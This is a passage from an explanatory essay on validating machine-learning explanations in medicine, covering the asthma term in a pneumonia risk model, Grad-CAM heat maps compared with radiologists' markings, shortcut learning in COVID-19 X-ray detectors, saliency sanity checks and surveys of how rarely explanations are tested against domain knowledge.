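The evidence for the term is conclusive, since the graph is part of the model and anyone can read the term off it.

The evidence for the pattern is also good. It appeared in the rule learner, logistic regression and the GA2M. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted new GAMs to pneumonia records from the same source, which covers inpatients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. After adjusting for the other attributes, they found that patients with a history of asthma had 20% lower odds of death, equivalent to a risk of about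 8% rather than 10%. They report that the result did not depend on the type of model or algorithm.

Such agreement isn't guaranteed. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several algorithms for fitting GAMs on ten datasets, including the pneumonia one. The best four differed by less than 0.2 percentage points in average AUC but could produce very different curves. The clearest contradiction was in models that used Florida court records to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. One algorithm's model showed almost no effect of race (AUC 0.745), while another's showed a strong effect (AUC 0.743). An analyst who saw only the first model might conclude that the data contained no racial disparity.

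This can happen because attributes carry overlapping information. An algorithm that always picks the most informative attribute next will give it the credit for anything it shares with others, while one that takes the attributes in turn will spread the credit among them. Their predictions are nearly the same. Algorithms also differ in the shapes they can fit. Splines, the traditional choice, are smooth curves that blur sudden jumps.

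To see which algorithms recover the truth, Chang and colleagues kept the real patients' attributes but generated artificial outcomes from curves they chose. They scored each algorithm on how closely it reproduced those curves, from 0 for the worst algorithm to 100 for the best, and recorded its lowest score over five kinds of curve. On the pneumonia data, the lowest scores were 3.6 for splines and 64.4 for FLAM, an algorithm that favours flat stretches with occasional jumps. Their AUCs on the real outcomes were almost identical, at 0.852 and 0.853, so comparing accuracy would not have shown that one set of curves might be badly wrong.

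The asthma term is less affected by this problem than most. Asthma is a yes-or-no attribute, so its term is a single step, and only the height of that step could vary. The finer details of the age curve are less certain. Caruana and colleagues noticed small jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. They suggested that the first might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, but also listed overfitting and correlation with other attributes as possible causes.

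### Whether treatment is the cause

The claim about treatment has much less evidence. Caruana and colleagues don't report how many asthma patients went to intensive care, and none of the 46 attributes records a treatment, so their analysis could not have shown the explanation to be wrong.

Caruana and colleagues applied the same reasoning to other terms. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, and they suspected that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care. They said in 2015 that both cases needed further investigation. They explained the cancer term, which raises the predicted risk, by the biology of cancer and its treatment. If an analyst attributes every expected effect to biology and every unexpected one to good care, no curve can be evidence against these explanations. Lengerich and colleagues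 again attribute the asthma, lung disease and chest pain effects to treatment, but they have no treatment records for these pneumonia patients either.

At least two other explanations would fit. Doctors may admit people with asthma when their pneumonia is still fairly mild, which would make the asthma patients in a dataset of inpatients less ill from the start. The model adjusts for signs of severity such as breathing rate and blood pressure, but probably not perfectly. Alternatively, asthma or asthma medicine might change how the body responds to infection.

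The 2009 influenza pandemic provided a closer test. Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues (2013), in *Differences between asthmatics and nonasthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection*, studied 1,520 patients in 75 British hospitals. Of those with asthma, 11.2% died or needed intensive care, compared with 19.8% of the others. Extra intensive care can hardly have protected the asthma patients, since they were less likely to reach intensive care or die, but other differences in care might have. Roberts, Salmon and colleagues (2019), in *Allergic Airway Disease Prevents Lethal Synergy of Influenza A Virus-Streptococcus pneumoniae Coinfection*, mention earlier admission and prior use of inhaled steroids as possible reasons. But according to MDedge's *Asthma blunted worst H1N1 outcomes*, a report on the British data, the asthma patients were just as sick on admission, and people who took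 inhaled steroids for other conditions had no such advantage.

American data from the same pandemic partly confirm that doctors treated patients with and without asthma differently. In *Asthma in patients hospitalized with pandemic influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection*, 61% of patients with asthma received oral or intravenous steroids, compared with 29% of those without, but the two groups were about equally likely to get antiviral drugs.

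One can also compare patients who are all already in intensive care. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers 2,469 such patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 34.4% of those without asthma had died, compared with 21.6% of the 125 with stable asthma. If access to intensive care were the whole explanation, this gap should have been much smaller. The comparison is crude because the asthma patients may have been younger or less ill. In another intensive-care study, *Impact of chronic respiratory diseases on re-intubation rate in critically ill patients*, the asthma patients were younger, but their mortality was still lower after adjustment for age.

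A team at the Cleveland Clinic expected asthma to be protective for biological reasons, according to Consult QD's *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality*. They reasoned that asthma keeps parts of the immune system more active, and predicted that asthma patients would get sepsis less often and less severely. Medical Xpress' *Protective association identified for asthma against sepsis* (2017) reports that asthma patients did have a lower risk of sepsis among people hospitalised with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. Asthma is a less obvious reason to rush a patient to intensive care for a skin infection than for pneumonia.

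Roberts and colleagues tested the biological idea in mice, which get no hospital treatment. They gave some mice an allergic airway disease resembling asthma, then infected them with influenza and later with pneumococcus, a bacterium that often causes pneumonia. Mice recovering from the allergic disease survived the double infection, which killed mice without the disease. The allergic mice produced less interferon gamma, a signalling protein that hampers the lung cells that clear bacteria. When the researchers added the protein, the mice cleared the bacteria less well. The groups were small, and the team had earlier found that the allergic disease can help or harm mice with influenza, depending on its timing.

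None of these studies repeats the pneumonia project with treatment records added, and most concern other infections. Still, they make it doubtful that intensive care explains the whole pattern. Treatment remains a likely cause of part of it, but the standard account presents the treatment explanation as a known fact when its main source only asserts it.

### Curves that bend at treatment thresholds

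Lengerich and colleagues had better evidence for treatment effects elsewhere. Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement crosses a round number, but the underlying danger presumably rises smoothly. A sudden drop in the risk curve at a round number, or a fall where the danger should still be rising, may therefore show where treatment begins. In the pneumonia data, for example, survival was better when creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys remove) was above 5 mg/dL, which indicates advanced kidney trouble.

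To check this interpretation, they first simulated patients under eight combinations of treatment benefit and adherence to a threshold, and obtained the same kinds of jumps and reversals. This shows only that treatment could produce such curves. They then turned to MIMIC-IV, a set of 76,540 intensive-care stays at one hospital system, which does record treatments. There the risk of death was highest at creatinine levels between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell at higher levels, while the use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 and again at 6. The risk from high blood sodium began to fall at 150 mEq/L, where doctors gave more water and electrolytes.

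The second check is much stronger than the argument about asthma, because it would have failed if treatment had shown no change near the bends. However, a hospital database lists many treatments, so an analyst who already knows where the curve bends has a good chance of finding one that changes nearby. Some of the jumps may also be artifacts of the algorithm. Lengerich and colleagues used GAMs built from decision trees. When Chang and colleagues fitted tree-based GAMs to artificial data in which the true blood-pressure curve was smooth, the models still showed a sudden jump at 225. Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies are necessary to establish the causal links.

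### Editing the model by hand

Caruana and colleagues propose that experts repair terms like the asthma one. An expert can delete the term, which sets its contribution to zero for everyone, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the baseline. In a talk, Caruana (2017) went further and said that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a model before anyone uses it in healthcare.

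There is a good case for this edit. It is visible to anyone who looks at the model and easy to undo, and the alternatives are to use a model with a known danger or to give up an accurate one. The expert doesn't need to be certain that treatment explains the pattern, because editing the model wrongly is usually a smaller mistake than wrongly leaving it alone. If asthma really is protective, the edit will send some patients to hospital unnecessarily, which is expensive and exposes them to other infections. But if treatment does explain the pattern and nobody edits the model, asthma patients may die at home.

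Deciding what the edited term should be is harder. The data don't show how asthma patients would fare without their usual care, so an expert who redraws the term has to supply the number. Deleting the term assumes that asthma makes no difference, which is also a guess. The problem may also remain in other terms. Chronic lung disease lowers the predicted risk too, so if the treatment account is right, a patient with both conditions would still look safer than she is. Retraining the model without the asthma attribute might not help, because the terms for correlated attributes would absorb some of its effect.

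The usual test on held-out patients also can't show whether an edit was right. Those patients received the same care as the training patients, so a model that correctly raises the risk for asthma will probably predict their deaths slightly worse than the original did. Only the expert's beliefs about cause and effect can justify the edit, and in this case those beliefs have only partial support.

The danger grows if experts edit every term that surprises them. Among the three conditions, Lengerich and colleagues report the largest protective effect for a history of chest pain, which lowered the odds of death by more than 30%. This might be another result of prompt treatment, or something doctors don't yet know about pneumonia. In either case, deleting the term would make the model agree better with current medical opinion. An expert who has to decide now can reasonably choose the safer setting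 if she records it as a precaution and keeps the original curve for someone to investigate.

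## Heat maps on medical scans compared with radiologists' markings

A doctor could find the asthma term in the pneumonia model and question it. A neural network that classifies chest X-rays has no such term, because its inputs are pixels, and a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist. Developers usually provide a heat map instead, which colours the parts of the scan that most affected the output. An obvious way to check a heat map is to compare the coloured areas with those a radiologist would mark.

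### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

One of the most widely used methods is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across an image and record, in a grid called a feature map, how strongly each filter responds at each place. The last of these layers may have a thousand feature maps, and the network calculates its score for each diagnosis from them. Grad-CAM then takes five steps:

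1. Run the scan through the network and keep the last feature maps, A¹, A² and so on, and the score y for the diagnosis in question.
2. Calculate the gradient for every cell of every feature map, which is how fast y would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each feature map. This gives the map's weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results cell by cell, and replace negative totals with zero: heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
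5. Stretch the grid to the size of the scan and colour it.

Here is an invented example with four cells and two feature maps, whose weights are 0.5 and −0.2.

| Cell | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heat map will be brightest at the top left of the scan. Suppose feature map 1 responds to hazy patches of lung. A radiologist who sees a hazy patch there will probably agree with the heat map. But if feature map 1 responded to metal lettering instead, every number in the table could be the same. The heat map shows only where the evidence was, because adding up the feature maps discards which of them responded.

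Selvaraju and colleagues noticed something similar in photographs. Their heat map located a cat well but didn't make clear why the network had called it a tiger cat. They attributed this to the map's low resolution, which is part of the problem. DenseNet-121, a network common in X-ray research, reduces a scan of 320 by 320 pixels to a grid of 10 by 10, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. But even with a sharper map, a radiologist would have to guess which property of the marked area mattered. The map gives her too little information to compare with what she knows about disease. It still isn't a quasi-explanation, because it refers to places in the chest, which are familiar to her.

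### Seven methods against five radiologists

The best-known comparison with experts is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta and colleagues, 2022). It tested seven ways of making heat maps, including Grad-CAM, on networks trained to detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart, and support devices like tubes and pacemakers. Two radiologists outlined each finding on the test scans to provide the reference. Three others independently outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree.

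Saporta and colleagues turned each heat map into an outline by keeping only the cells above a brightness threshold, then scored it in two ways. Intersection over union is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one. If a heat map covers 300 square millimetres, the reference covers 200 and they share 100, the score is 100/400, or 0.25. The hit rate is more lenient. It is the share of heat maps whose brightest point falls anywhere inside the reference outline. For this measure, the three radiologists each marked a single point too.

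Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally did best, but it still scored an average of 24% below the radiologists on overlap and 29% below them on hit rate. The gap was largest for lung lesions, which can be small. Grad-CAM also did poorly on complicated shapes, and where a scan had several separate abnormalities it often produced one large blob. It scored higher than the radiologists on overlap for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material). This result reflects the radiologists' performance as much as Grad-CAM's, since experts evidently disagree about where some findings end.

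The result for support devices shows most clearly that a network can be accurate even when its heat maps match experts' markings poorly. The networks detected these devices almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heat map's brightest point fell on the device only 35.5% of the time.

Heat maps from newer models still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used 520 of the same radiologist-marked findings. Grad-CAM's brightest point was inside the reference outline for 57.5% of them with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

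### Two explanations for a poor match

A heat map can miss the radiologist's outline because it misrepresents the network, or because it correctly shows that the network used something else. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these happened, so the mismatch alone doesn't show that the heat maps are bad.

A heat map's overlap with a radiologist's marking measures how plausible the map is, not how faithful it is to the model. The radiologist marks the disease, but the network may rely on something else, such as a letter in the corner of the scan. A faithful map would then highlight the letter and score zero, while an unfaithful map that highlights the diseased lung would score high. A researcher who chooses between methods by their overlap scores would choose the unfaithful one.

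High scores are ambiguous too. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the convolutional network's heat maps hit an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time on scans from the hospital that supplied the training data. But an enlarged heart is big and in a predictable place, so a method that ignored the network and always coloured the middle of the chest would probably do well too.

Building the map into the model can avoid part of this problem. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a network that scores patches of the scan separately and combines the scores, so its heat map displays the patch scores themselves. Across ten findings, the network was about as accurate as a conventional one, with an AUC of 0.907 against 0.908. If such a map misses the radiologist's outline, the error must be in the model. The map still doesn't show what in a patch produced its score.

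### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) suspected that these networks were using something other than the disease. The usual training data combined COVID-19 scans from one source with scans of patients from another source who were healthy or had other illnesses. DeGrave and colleagues assembled a dataset of this kind, with 408 positive scans from websites and figures in scientific papers and about 112,000 negative scans from a single American hospital. A network could therefore label every scan correctly by using any consistent difference between the sources, without detecting the disease.

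DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way as the earlier teams. The networks did very well on new scans from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on scans from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models lost as much. The drop also remained when the researchers counted only the Spanish scans on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This tested another possible reason for the drop, which was that scans in publications show unusually obvious disease, while some Spanish patients had tested positive without visible signs.

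The researchers made heat maps with a method called Expected Gradients to find out what the networks were using. Some colour fell on the lungs, but a good deal fell where radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19: on the letters marking the patient's left or right side, on arrows added for publication, and on the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the shoulders.

They also trained a second kind of network to make negative scans resemble positive ones and vice versa. The changes show what differs between the two groups as well as where. The altered scans had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but their lettering and borders often changed as well.

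DeGrave and colleagues then tested this plausible explanation of the heat maps by editing scans. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative scan and measured the change in the predicted odds of COVID-19. As a negative control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scan receives the other scan's marker | −5.63 | divided by about 280 |
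| Negative scan receives the other scan's marker | +13.85 | multiplied by about a million |
| Shoulders of a negative scan moved to the top corners | +6.57 | multiplied by about 700 |

The reported significance values imply that no random patch lowered the positive scan's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative scan's score more than it did. This test could have failed, and its result does not depend on whether the heat maps were faithful.

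Testing at another hospital is not enough to rule out shortcuts. For example, patients' positions differed between positive and negative scans in both datasets that DeGrave and colleagues used, so a network that relied on position would keep some of its accuracy in Spain. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

Heat maps are also badly suited to finding some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative scans in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, differ in sharpness and contrast. Three datasets curated by medical professionals did not have this problem. Sharpness is a property of the whole image, so a heat map has no particular spot to highlight. A network that relied on sharpness might well produce a heat map centred on the lungs, which would be falsely reassuring.

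### Heat maps from networks with random weights

If a heat map shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the heat maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the new labels. Because those labels had no relation to the images, the network could only guess when shown new ones.

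Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did plain gradients, which mark the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. Guided Backpropagation, which produces crisp pictures by discarding negative gradients at each layer, failed. Its heat maps hardly changed even when the entire network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model.

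Grad-CAM's inventors had multiplied it by Guided Backpropagation to show which features of the cat the network had found, as well as where the cat was. The combination brought out the stripes and pointed ears. It also failed the tests, so the convincing detail seems to have come from the photograph rather than from anything the network had learned about tiger cats.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result when Adebayo and colleagues randomized much of the network. A person could still make out the photographed bird in the heat map, because the method multiplies the image by a kind of averaged gradient, and the image's outlines show through whatever the gradient is. But the positive and negative values were scrambled, and the correlation with the original map dropped to about zero. DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, an extension of this method, which is a good reason to put more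 weight on their marker swaps than on their heat maps.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions how much the tests prove, arguing that the results depend on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a heat map has little else to mark, whatever the network has learned. The researchers made images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation marked the right object, and its maps for a random network looked clearly different from those for the trained one. On this evidence, the tests give no reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues had also found that their combined maps helped untrained people pick the stronger of two networks that gave identical answers, which suggests that the maps contain some information about the network.

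A method that fails the randomization test on one set of images may still be useful on others. Passing shows only that a heat map depends on the weights in some way, not that it is accurate. The Grad-CAM maps of Chapagai and colleagues passed easily. After they randomized the last layer of each network, the correlation between old and new maps was 0.03 for one network and −0.13 for the other. However, the original maps were nearly useless for spotting mistakes.

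### Whether an odd heat map exposes an error

People who defend heat maps can accept most of this and still argue that a bad match is a warning, without claiming that a good match proves anything. If the colour falls on the lettering, either the map or the model is wrong, and somebody should find out which. DeGrave and colleagues did this successfully, but they were researchers looking for a flaw that affected thousands of scans and could follow up with experiments, whereas a doctor has one scan, one heat map and a few minutes.

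Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps can warn about individual scans. They trained networks on scans from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. About half or more of the findings that the networks reported were false alarms. For each reported finding they measured how strongly the heat map was concentrated on the chest, compared with an even spread over the image. They then calculated how well this separated correct findings from false alarms, as an AUC (0.5 is chance). These are the results for the convolutional network:

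| | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported findings that were wrong | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| Concentration of the heat map on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| The network's own confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The network's confidence predicted its errors modestly well, and the heat map did worse everywhere. Combining the two never improved the predictions by more than about 0.01. In Hanoi it made them worse, because slightly more concentrated maps had gone with more errors at the training hospital, but the reverse was true in Hanoi. The results were probably weak because a false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its heat map looks as sensible as that of a correct finding.

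How much a heat map concentrates on the chest is a crude measure, and a radiologist might notice subtler oddities. Chapagai and colleagues did not test whether radiologists would. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, 37 of them using heat maps or similar methods. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that it rose, and of the 34 that measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported an improvement. But the median study had only ten participants, and the review rated just eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

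The better studies are less encouraging about heat maps. In one, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. When the heat map changed a surgeon's mind, the change was wrong 31% of the time. A study that compared only doctors using both the AI and heat maps with doctors using neither would have found the six-point gain, but could not have shown that most of it came from the prediction.

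Higher trust is good only if it is warranted, so the crucial experiment is to show clinicians wrong predictions and see whether the explanations help them object. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested safety in roughly this way. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed 86% of the AI's suggestions even when these were deliberately wrong, although not all the explanations were heat maps.

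Ud Din and colleagues also describe a larger experiment, which they left out of their main count because people had drawn its explanations by hand. Across 2,760 decisions about mammograms by 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study in which explanations did not offset the harm that a systematically biased model did to clinicians' decisions.

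Ten radiologists rated heat maps for prostate MRI poorly and complained that the maps marked the wrong places. They also came to trust the AI less. Their loss of trust was justified if the model was using the wrong evidence, but not if the model was sound and only the heat maps were wrong.

The two studies that found a safety benefit used other designs. One showed doctors similar past cases, and the other presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues think such formats work better because doctors have to compare alternatives instead of glancing at a coloured region. This is plausible, but the two studies were small, with 16 and 10 participants. The most rigorous experiment in favour of example-based explanations had 118 participants, none of whom were medical experts.

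## How often published studies test explanations against domain knowledge

Radiologists, pathologists and biologists know a great deal about tumours that does not come from any one dataset, so researchers who explain cancer models have plenty to compare their explanations with. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, counted how often they do so. Their review covers 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied machine learning to scans and tried to explain the results. In 178 of these, the researchers reported no check of the explanations at all. The other 193 used four kinds of check:

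| Kind of check | Studies | Share of all 371 | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts or users | 104 | 28.0% | Used interviews, surveys or usability tests to find out whether the explanations fitted doctors' reasoning |
| Mixed methods | 74 | 19.9% | Combined two or more kinds of check |
| Quantitative measures | 10 | 2.7% | Calculated scores such as AUC, or the consistency of feature rankings |
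| Clinical knowledge | 8 | 2.2% | Compared results with tissue findings or accepted radiological standards, or checked that the same features mattered across parts of the data |

The groups add up to 196 because a few studies belong to more than one. The overlap must be small, because the total would be at least 341 if Fotopoulos and colleagues had also counted each of the 74 mixed studies under the methods it combined. The group of eight therefore probably leaves out any mixed study that compared its explanations with clinical knowledge. If all 74 had made such a comparison, the number would rise to 82, or 22% of the studies. The real number is probably much lower, because the mixed studies usually paired expert feedback with a quantitative measure. In one, radiologists reviewed a list of important features, and in another, the researchers considered readers' feedback alongside the model's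 AUC.

Even the count of eight may be too high. Checking that the same features matter across parts of a dataset uses no knowledge from outside it, and some of the comparisons with tissue findings concerned the model's predictions, not its explanations. The quantitative group has a similar problem, since AUC also measures only how good the predictions are.

Fotopoulos and colleagues report that in the 104 studies with experts or users, the experts typically judged only whether an explanation appeared reasonable. They also found that researchers rarely compared explanations systematically with established clinical or biological knowledge, and seldom used the results of these checks to change the model. Some of the 104 studies could still contain real tests against clinical knowledge.

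### Counting studies with human participants

Surveys of the wider literature mostly address an easier question, whether researchers tested their explanations on people at all. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the research database Scopus. They narrowed these to 253 whose titles or abstracts contained terms that suggested human testing. They read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest included some kind of human study, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

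This percentage is a minimum, because the keyword filter was narrow. A title or abstract had to contain "human", "user" or a close variant just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The filter did not include "study", "expert" or "clinician", so it could miss a paper whose abstract contained the phrase "a user study with 40 radiologists". It could also miss any paper that described its human study only in the main text.

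Other surveys confirm that the filter missed many studies. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues found user studies in 11% of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences (*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, 2026). They had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each paper. It agreed with a human on 22 of the 25 answers they checked, so a figure as low as 11% is approximate. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues (2023), which found that one in three of 300 papers from leading AI conferences offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples.

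| Survey | Papers | Share that tested explanations with people |
|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 from leading AI conferences | about 20% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 found by keyword | at least 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine learning conferences | 11% |

The surveys cover different kinds of papers, so the table doesn't show a decline since 2023. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have human studies.

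None of these percentages measures how often researchers test explanations against domain knowledge. Suh and colleagues counted a paper if it included any human experiment, and many of the experiments only asked people whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse one. They did not count comparisons of explanations with human annotations. By their scoring, a paper would get credit for asking students whether a heat map is explainable, but not for measuring its overlap with radiologists' outlines or for using new biopsies to test the link between the density of a breast mass and cancer.

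Suh and colleagues set out to measure whether people understand explanations, and their scoring is reasonable for that purpose. But lay participants can show only that an explanation is clear. A student who correctly predicts a skin cancer model's output may not know whether the explanation makes medical sense. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that studies aimed at scientific discovery probably don't need such broad testing, because experts in the field can check the discovered principles directly, but they suspect that these studies are a small minority.

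Many user studies also have weaknesses in their design or reporting. Of the 128 that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report how many people took part. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers they reviewed lacked features such as a baseline comparison or a negative control using placebo explanations, which carry no useful information.

### What researchers ask clinicians

Studies in healthcare more often recruit people who could make the comparison with domain knowledge. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, reviewed 82 user studies, 75 of which had participants with medical training. The researchers usually asked these participants about something else:

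| What the researchers measured | Studies, of 82 |
|---|---|
| Trust: whether users have confidence in the system | 31 |
| Expectedness: whether the explanation contains what users anticipated | 25 |
| Information correctness: whether its content is accurate by the standards of the field | 11 |
| Correctness: whether it matches the model's reasoning | 1 |

Information correctness is the closest to a test against domain knowledge, but it can be quite superficial. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues give the example of an explanation that refers to parts of the anatomy on an X-ray, where the information is correct if those parts are labeled correctly. An explanation could label every rib correctly and still give a bad reason for the diagnosis. Expectedness concerns the reasons, but explanations rate higher on it when they agree with what the doctor already believed.

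The studies often had few participants. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer. *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts*, another survey of this literature, reports that researchers rarely tested whether their results were statistically significant, which led to overly optimistic conclusions.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies and found none that tested faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation describes the model. Most of the studies used heat maps. Clinicians or other experts formally reviewed the explanations in 28 studies. In 56, the researchers checked whether the explanation pointed to a sensible part of the anatomy, but mostly by eye. Only six used a formal measure, such as overlap with an expert's outline.

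Machine learning researchers tend to do roughly the opposite. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness. An explained model needs to be tested for both faithfulness and agreement with domain knowledge, but each group of researchers tends to collect the evidence that is easier for it to get. For example, dentists can review a heat map together in an afternoon, and a computer scientist can run an erasure test at her desk.

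### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted evaluations into three levels that reviewers of the field still use.

| Level | Who takes part | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Software measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the length of a rule or how well it matches the model |
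| Human-grounded | Often lay people | Participants do a simplified task |
| Application-grounded | Experts | Participants do the real task, such as diagnosing patients with the system's help, and the researchers compare their performance with a baseline |

*Explain To Decide* (2023) lists three tasks that suit the middle level. In a forced choice, participants pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they use the explanation to predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they work out how the input would have to change to produce a different output.

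Each level tests explanations in conditions closer to real use than the one before, which also makes it more expensive. But an explanation can pass at every level without anyone comparing it with domain theory. In the pneumonia model, for example, a history of asthma lowers the predicted risk of death. That explanation is short and describes the model exactly, so it would do well on functional measures. Lay people could easily use it to predict which of two otherwise identical patients the model would rate as safer.

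For the application-grounded level, suppose doctors estimate the risk of death for patients in old hospital records, and only some of the doctors see the explanation. Asthma patients in those records died less often than similar patients without asthma. Doctors who followed the model on asthma would therefore make better estimates than those who relied on their medical knowledge, and the explanation would pass this test too.

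A more realistic experiment might expose the problem if doctors used the model to decide whom to send home and researchers then followed the patients. That would be close to a prospective test, but patients could die. Asking a lung specialist whether asthma should protect people from pneumonia avoids that risk and raises the same doubt. Doshi-Velez and Kim were classifying ways to evaluate interpretability, so their scheme need not cover this question. But it is a mistake to treat success at the scheme's highest level as evidence that the explanation is true of the world.

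### Why researchers stop at the weaker claim

The most obvious reason is that experts are busy and hard to recruit, especially those who did not help build the tool. Suh and colleagues saw a number of papers that used only two or three experts. In an AIhub article, researchers describe testing three popular explanation methods with professional fraud analysts. The analysts had to take time from their regular work, and none of the methods improved their decisions compared with the baseline. Researchers who want to publish a new method may reasonably hesitate to run a test that could take months and show no benefit.

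Explanations are also hard to check against a right answer. A biopsy can show whether a diagnosis was correct, but most explanations have no equivalent test. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 15 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Different tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results for the same method, and experts can disagree about the domain, as radiologists did about the density of breast masses.

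If a lack of agreed answers discourages testing, testing should be more common in fields with written standards. Cancer imaging provides some evidence of this. In a subset of the studies that Fotopoulos and colleagues examined, researchers validated their explanations in 77% of mammography studies and 72% of ultrasound studies, but in fewer than half of those using CT or MRI. Radiologists have standard checklists for describing abnormalities in the breast and thyroid, which doctors often examine with mammography or ultrasound. The checklists may make it easier to say what a good explanation should contain, although Fotopoulos and colleagues didn't test this.

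Some researchers do not think a test is necessary. In the survey by Suh and colleagues, many papers without a human study treated their method as self-evidently explainable, for instance because it produced short explanations or used ordinary language.

Researchers may also have more to gain from inventing methods than from testing them. Moshkovitz and colleagues want the research community to give more credit for good evaluation, as do Pičulin and colleagues. Of the 617 conference papers in the Moshkovitz survey, 77% proposed a new method. The same pattern would arise if few people submitted anything else, so this figure doesn't show that reviewers are to blame. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) recalls that a workshop he and his colleagues organised in 2023 specifically for practical applications of explainable AI received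 surprisingly few papers about them.

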